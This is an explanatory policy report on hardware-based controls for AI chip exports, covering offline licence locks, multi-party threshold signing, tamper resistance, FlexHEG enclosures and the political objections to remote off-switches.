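A location check can show that a chip is in the wrong country, but the chip keeps working until somebody retrieves it. A chip that needed a current digital licence to run would stop by itself when the licence expired. Researchers call this offline licensing. No AI chip on sale is publicly known to work this way, although some already contain many of the necessary parts.

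### How the lock works

The licence is a short computer file. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes a version that identifies one chip, has a serial number of its own and states how much work the chip may do. The approver signs the file with a private key that it keeps secret. The chip stores the matching public key, which can check signatures but not make them, so an attacker who reads it still cannot forge a licence.

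The chip then goes through these steps:

1. It checks that the approver signed the licence, that the licence names this chip, and that the chip has not used it before.
2. It records the licence's number and adds the permitted work to a meter.
3. It runs normally while the meter counts down.
4. At zero, it stops and looks for another licence. If it finds none, it refuses to compute.

Petrie measures work in clock cycles, the ticks of a processor's clock. The sample licence allows 10^15 cycles, which would last just under seven days at an illustrative speed of 1.7 billion cycles a second.

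The lock depends on licences expiring because the owner of a diverted chip could keep it offline, out of reach of an "off" command. But an owner who expected a refusal might save up licences in advance. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, makes this harder by having the chip generate a new random number for each renewal. The approver signs that number, and the licence works only for that number. Any unused allowance disappears when the chip loses power. Licences would last for days, so a data centre that lost its internet connection would have time to send its requests by satellite or on a storage device.

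*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a proposal from the research organisation RAND in which an unlicensed chip would run at 1% of normal performance instead of stopping completely. Without a licence, the 10,000 H100s in Malaysia would have the computing power of 100 licensed ones.

### A sale with licences

None of these designs sets out how to sell a chip, so the following steps are original analysis. Suppose that the H100s bound for Malaysia had such a lock:

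1. The two companies confirm the sale, and the approver agrees to it.
2. The approver stops renewing the seller's licences. The seller switches the chips off to pack them, which wipes any remaining allowance.
3. The chips travel without licences, so a thief who took a crate could not use them.
4. The Malaysian firm installs the chips and sends the approver their serial numbers and new random numbers.
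5. The approver compares these with the registry, and the required parties sign new licences.

If only 9,940 chips arrive, the other 60 never get licences. Withholding licences would also help with false reports of losses. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that a government whose chips had gone missing could rebuild trust if others could verify that nobody was licensing them. But proving that an approver has not issued a licence is harder than proving that it has, according to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025).

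The lock cannot detect who owns or uses the chip. If the Malaysian firm secretly sold 2,000 chips but kept requesting renewals for them, the chips would keep working unless a location check or an inspection exposed the sale. Renting the chips to a forbidden customer would not trigger the lock either.

The length of the licence also matters, because the 10,000 chips could reach the draft treaty's training limit in about 28 hours. A seven-day licence would leave time for almost six training runs of that size.

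### Three keys

With a threshold signature, a licence is valid only if enough members of a group approve it. Suppose the group is the United States, Malaysia and a treaty body. Each holds a share of one private key, and enough shares together produce a single signature. A simpler method with much the same effect is to give each party its own key and have the chip count their signatures.

Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, give a short program for such a count, which they wrote for approving updates to a chip's built-in software. It ignores signatures from unknown parties, counts each party only once, and accepts the update when *k* of the *n* authorised parties have signed. The same rule could apply to licences:

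parties needed to issue a licence = k

parties needed to block a licence = n − k + 1

If all three must sign, any one of them can block. If any two are enough, blocking also takes two.

| Event | All three must sign | Any two must sign |
|---|---|---|
| Only the treaty body refuses | No licence | The two states overrule it |
| Only the United States refuses | No licence | Malaysia and the treaty body overrule it |
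| Only Malaysia refuses | No licence | The chips can run, though Malaysia could still seize them |
| One key is lost | Chips stop as their allowances run out | Licensing continues, but both remaining parties must sign |
| One key is stolen | The thief needs two more signatures | The thief needs one more signature |
| Two keys are stolen | The thief needs the third signature | The thief can license any chip |

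Suppose, for illustration, that each key has a 1% chance per year of being lost for good and a 1% chance of being stolen, independently of the others.

| Chance per year | All three must sign | Any two must sign |
|---|---|---|
| Lost keys stop all licensing | 1 − 0.99^3 ≈ 3% | 3 × 0.01^2 × 0.99 + 0.01^3 ≈ 0.03% |
| A thief can forge licences | 0.01^3 = 1 in 1,000,000 | About 1 in 3,400 |

The two-key rule is about 100 times less likely to leave every chip without a licence, but about 300 times more likely to let a thief forge one. It also lets two friendly states ignore the treaty body.

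A better rule would require all three signatures for the first licence after a transfer and any two for routine renewals. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes a similar arrangement for the rules that chips enforce, in which every approver must sign a change but a majority can extend the current rules. Neither the US nor the Malaysian government could then shut down a working data centre alone by refusing to renew its licence. However, stopping a diverted chip would also require two of the three signatories to refuse renewal.

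The chip also has to recognise the right receiving state, which may be unknown when TSMC makes the chip. Petrie's 2025 design builds the public keys permanently into the circuits. This prevents an owner from substituting another key, but it also prevents anyone from adding Malaysia's key later. Petrie and Aarne would let an approved update change the list of signers. With a true threshold signature, the parties could instead issue new shares of the same private key, provided that the former holders destroyed their old shares.

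Ansari found no prototype of a system in which several parties must sign before a training run can start, and rates the idea as speculative. One unanswered question is what should happen when a party does not respond.

### Which parts exist

In April 2024, Petrie estimated that a firmware (built-in software) update could let existing chips support offline licensing within a year, and that a first demonstration might take three months. Two years later, Ansari still classed hardware off-switches as "requires R&D", a category for ideas that are technically plausible but lack working prototypes.

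The H100 does have several useful features. It checks at start-up that the manufacturer signed its firmware, blocks a return to older versions, and can produce signed reports about its own state. It also counts operations and data transfers, but Ansari considers these counters weak against a cheating owner because they were designed for debugging. Licences that unlock hardware are already sold commercially. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) cite Intel On Demand, which requires customers to buy licences for certain chip functions.

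**Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees**, or FlexHEGs, would seal the AI chip in an enclosure with a "guarantee processor" that inspects everything going in and out. This processor could stop a training run at an agreed limit, or prove, without revealing the model, that the run had stayed below the limit. Opening the enclosure would wipe its secret keys and could permanently disable the chip. Petrie and colleagues want the design to be open source so that rival states can examine it.

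Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding this hardware to leading chip designs would take one to four years, and that the new chips would then need another 2.7 to 3.9 years to replace older ones in frontier AI development. If manufacturers had started in December 2026, the process would finish between mid-2030 and late 2034. Adding a device to existing chips could be quicker. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought developers could probably design and test one version of such a device in less than two years. But Al Ramiah and colleagues still called FlexHEGs conceptual in June 2025, and Ansari's 2026 review puts them in the same category as off-switches.

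**Limits on linking chips** would restrict how much data a group of chips can exchange with anything outside the group. Chips exchange far more data when training a large model together than when answering users' questions. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast connections to each other and very slow ones to everything else. The Malaysian firm could form 78 such groups from its 10,000 H100s and run finished models on them, but training one model across all the groups would be very inefficient. However, a single group could still perform 10^24 FLOP in about three months at the speed Scher and colleagues assume.

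Ansari considers limits built into the chip speculative and limits imposed by a data centre's other equipment near-term. Better training methods may weaken both kinds of limit, which is why Al Ramiah and colleagues doubt the limits' long-term value. Ansari reports that start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds.

| State of development | Features |
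|---|---|
| In shipped products | H100: firmware checks, protection against older firmware, signed reports, usage counters. Intel On Demand: paid licences for chip functions |
| Demonstrated or prototyped | Location checks on an H100; confidential tests of a model inside secure hardware; an add-on that measures a chip's power use |
| No public working prototype | Tamper-resistant licence locks for AI chips; complete FlexHEGs; multi-party approval of training runs; chip-level limits on linking |

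### The dispute over off-switches

The main objection to remote disablement is political. If the US government held the only signing key, it could stop renewing a country's licences during a trade dispute. Kellerman's *This Chip will Self-Destruct* calls this an enormous transfer of power to the United States and compares it with the F-35 fighter jet, which reportedly has no secret off-switch but depends on American maintenance, software and data.

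The concern became more concrete in 2026. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that, according to legal commentators, the US government had enforced export controls against access to a running AI model for the first time. A government willing to do that might also use a switch inside a chip.

China has already questioned Nvidia about backdoors in its chips, and Nvidia denies there are any. A licence lock would be disclosed, but it would still give an outsider the kind of control over the chips that China suspects is already built in.

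As one reply, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests giving several major states keys that could each license a chip, so that the chip would stop only if all of them agreed. That protects buyers well, but one sympathetic government could keep smuggled chips running, and a thief would need only one key. Petrie and colleagues propose a "bill of rights" under which small clusters, or models that the authorities had already approved, could always run. If these permanent permissions contained a loophole, however, nobody could reliably force owners to install a correction.

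The keys would also attract attackers, who could steal enough of them to license every smuggled chip, or destroy every copy and permanently disable the honest owners' chips. Petrie's 2025 paper recommends backups in several places, specialised secure hardware, and different keys for different batches of chips. Backups protect against destruction but give thieves more places to try, so the separate keys are especially valuable because they limit the damage from a theft.

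Buyers who dislike the lock may look for chips without one. Kellerman reports that the EU wants to raise its share of global chip manufacturing from 10% to 20% by 2030 but is on course for only 11.7%, so its companies will have few alternatives for some time. China is better placed to switch because it already makes some AI chips. Petrie and colleagues concede that any state able to make chips could gradually leave an agreement by producing unlocked ones.

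Petrie (2024) argues that a lock could also attract customers, if governments responded by allowing sales that they now prohibit. O’Gara and colleagues caution that governments might first need extremely high confidence in the technology. They also cite the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency developed in the 1990s to give government agencies access to private calls. It was never widely used, partly because of concerns about privacy and security flaws.

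**Tampering.** A lock that exists only in firmware is the easiest to break. An attacker can disturb the chip's voltage while it checks a signature, which may make it accept altered firmware. Petrie's 2025 design therefore spreads thousands of small locks across the chip, each controlling an essential circuit. Ten thousand locks would use about 0.5% of an H100's transistors, and an attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the circuits they control. The design is meant to stop a secret project with about $1 billion from unlocking 10,000 or more chips, but a state with its own chip engineers would be harder to stop.

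O’Gara and colleagues note that the microscopes and ion beams used in such attacks are getting cheaper. Ansari thinks a treaty should aim for tamper-evident chips rather than tamper-proof ones, so that inspectors could see that somebody had interfered. That goal is more realistic, but it works only if inspectors can still find the chip.

Sealed enclosures can also harm honest owners through false alarms. If each enclosure gave one false alarm every 100 years (an illustrative rate), 10,000 of them would give about 100 a year. If every alarm destroyed a chip, the Malaysian firm would lose about $3.1 million worth of chips a year, more than twice as many chips as it would lose to ordinary failures.

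**Older chips.** None of the hardware designs would affect the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that already exist. A firmware update could reach some of them, but smugglers would not install it. Petrie suggested in 2024 that the US government could make the update a condition of favourable treatment for future purchases, but that condition would work only on owners who planned to buy more chips lawfully.

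*The Closing Window* (2026) recommends that governments locate existing stockpiles now and require new chips to prove their location before they run. It also suggests limiting direct sales to small buyers and offering them cloud access instead, which would keep more chips in large data centres.

Old chips will matter less as faster ones replace them, but the estimate of 2.7 to 3.9 years assumes that the world's computing power keeps growing quickly. A treaty that slowed this growth would keep the unlocked chips important for longer.
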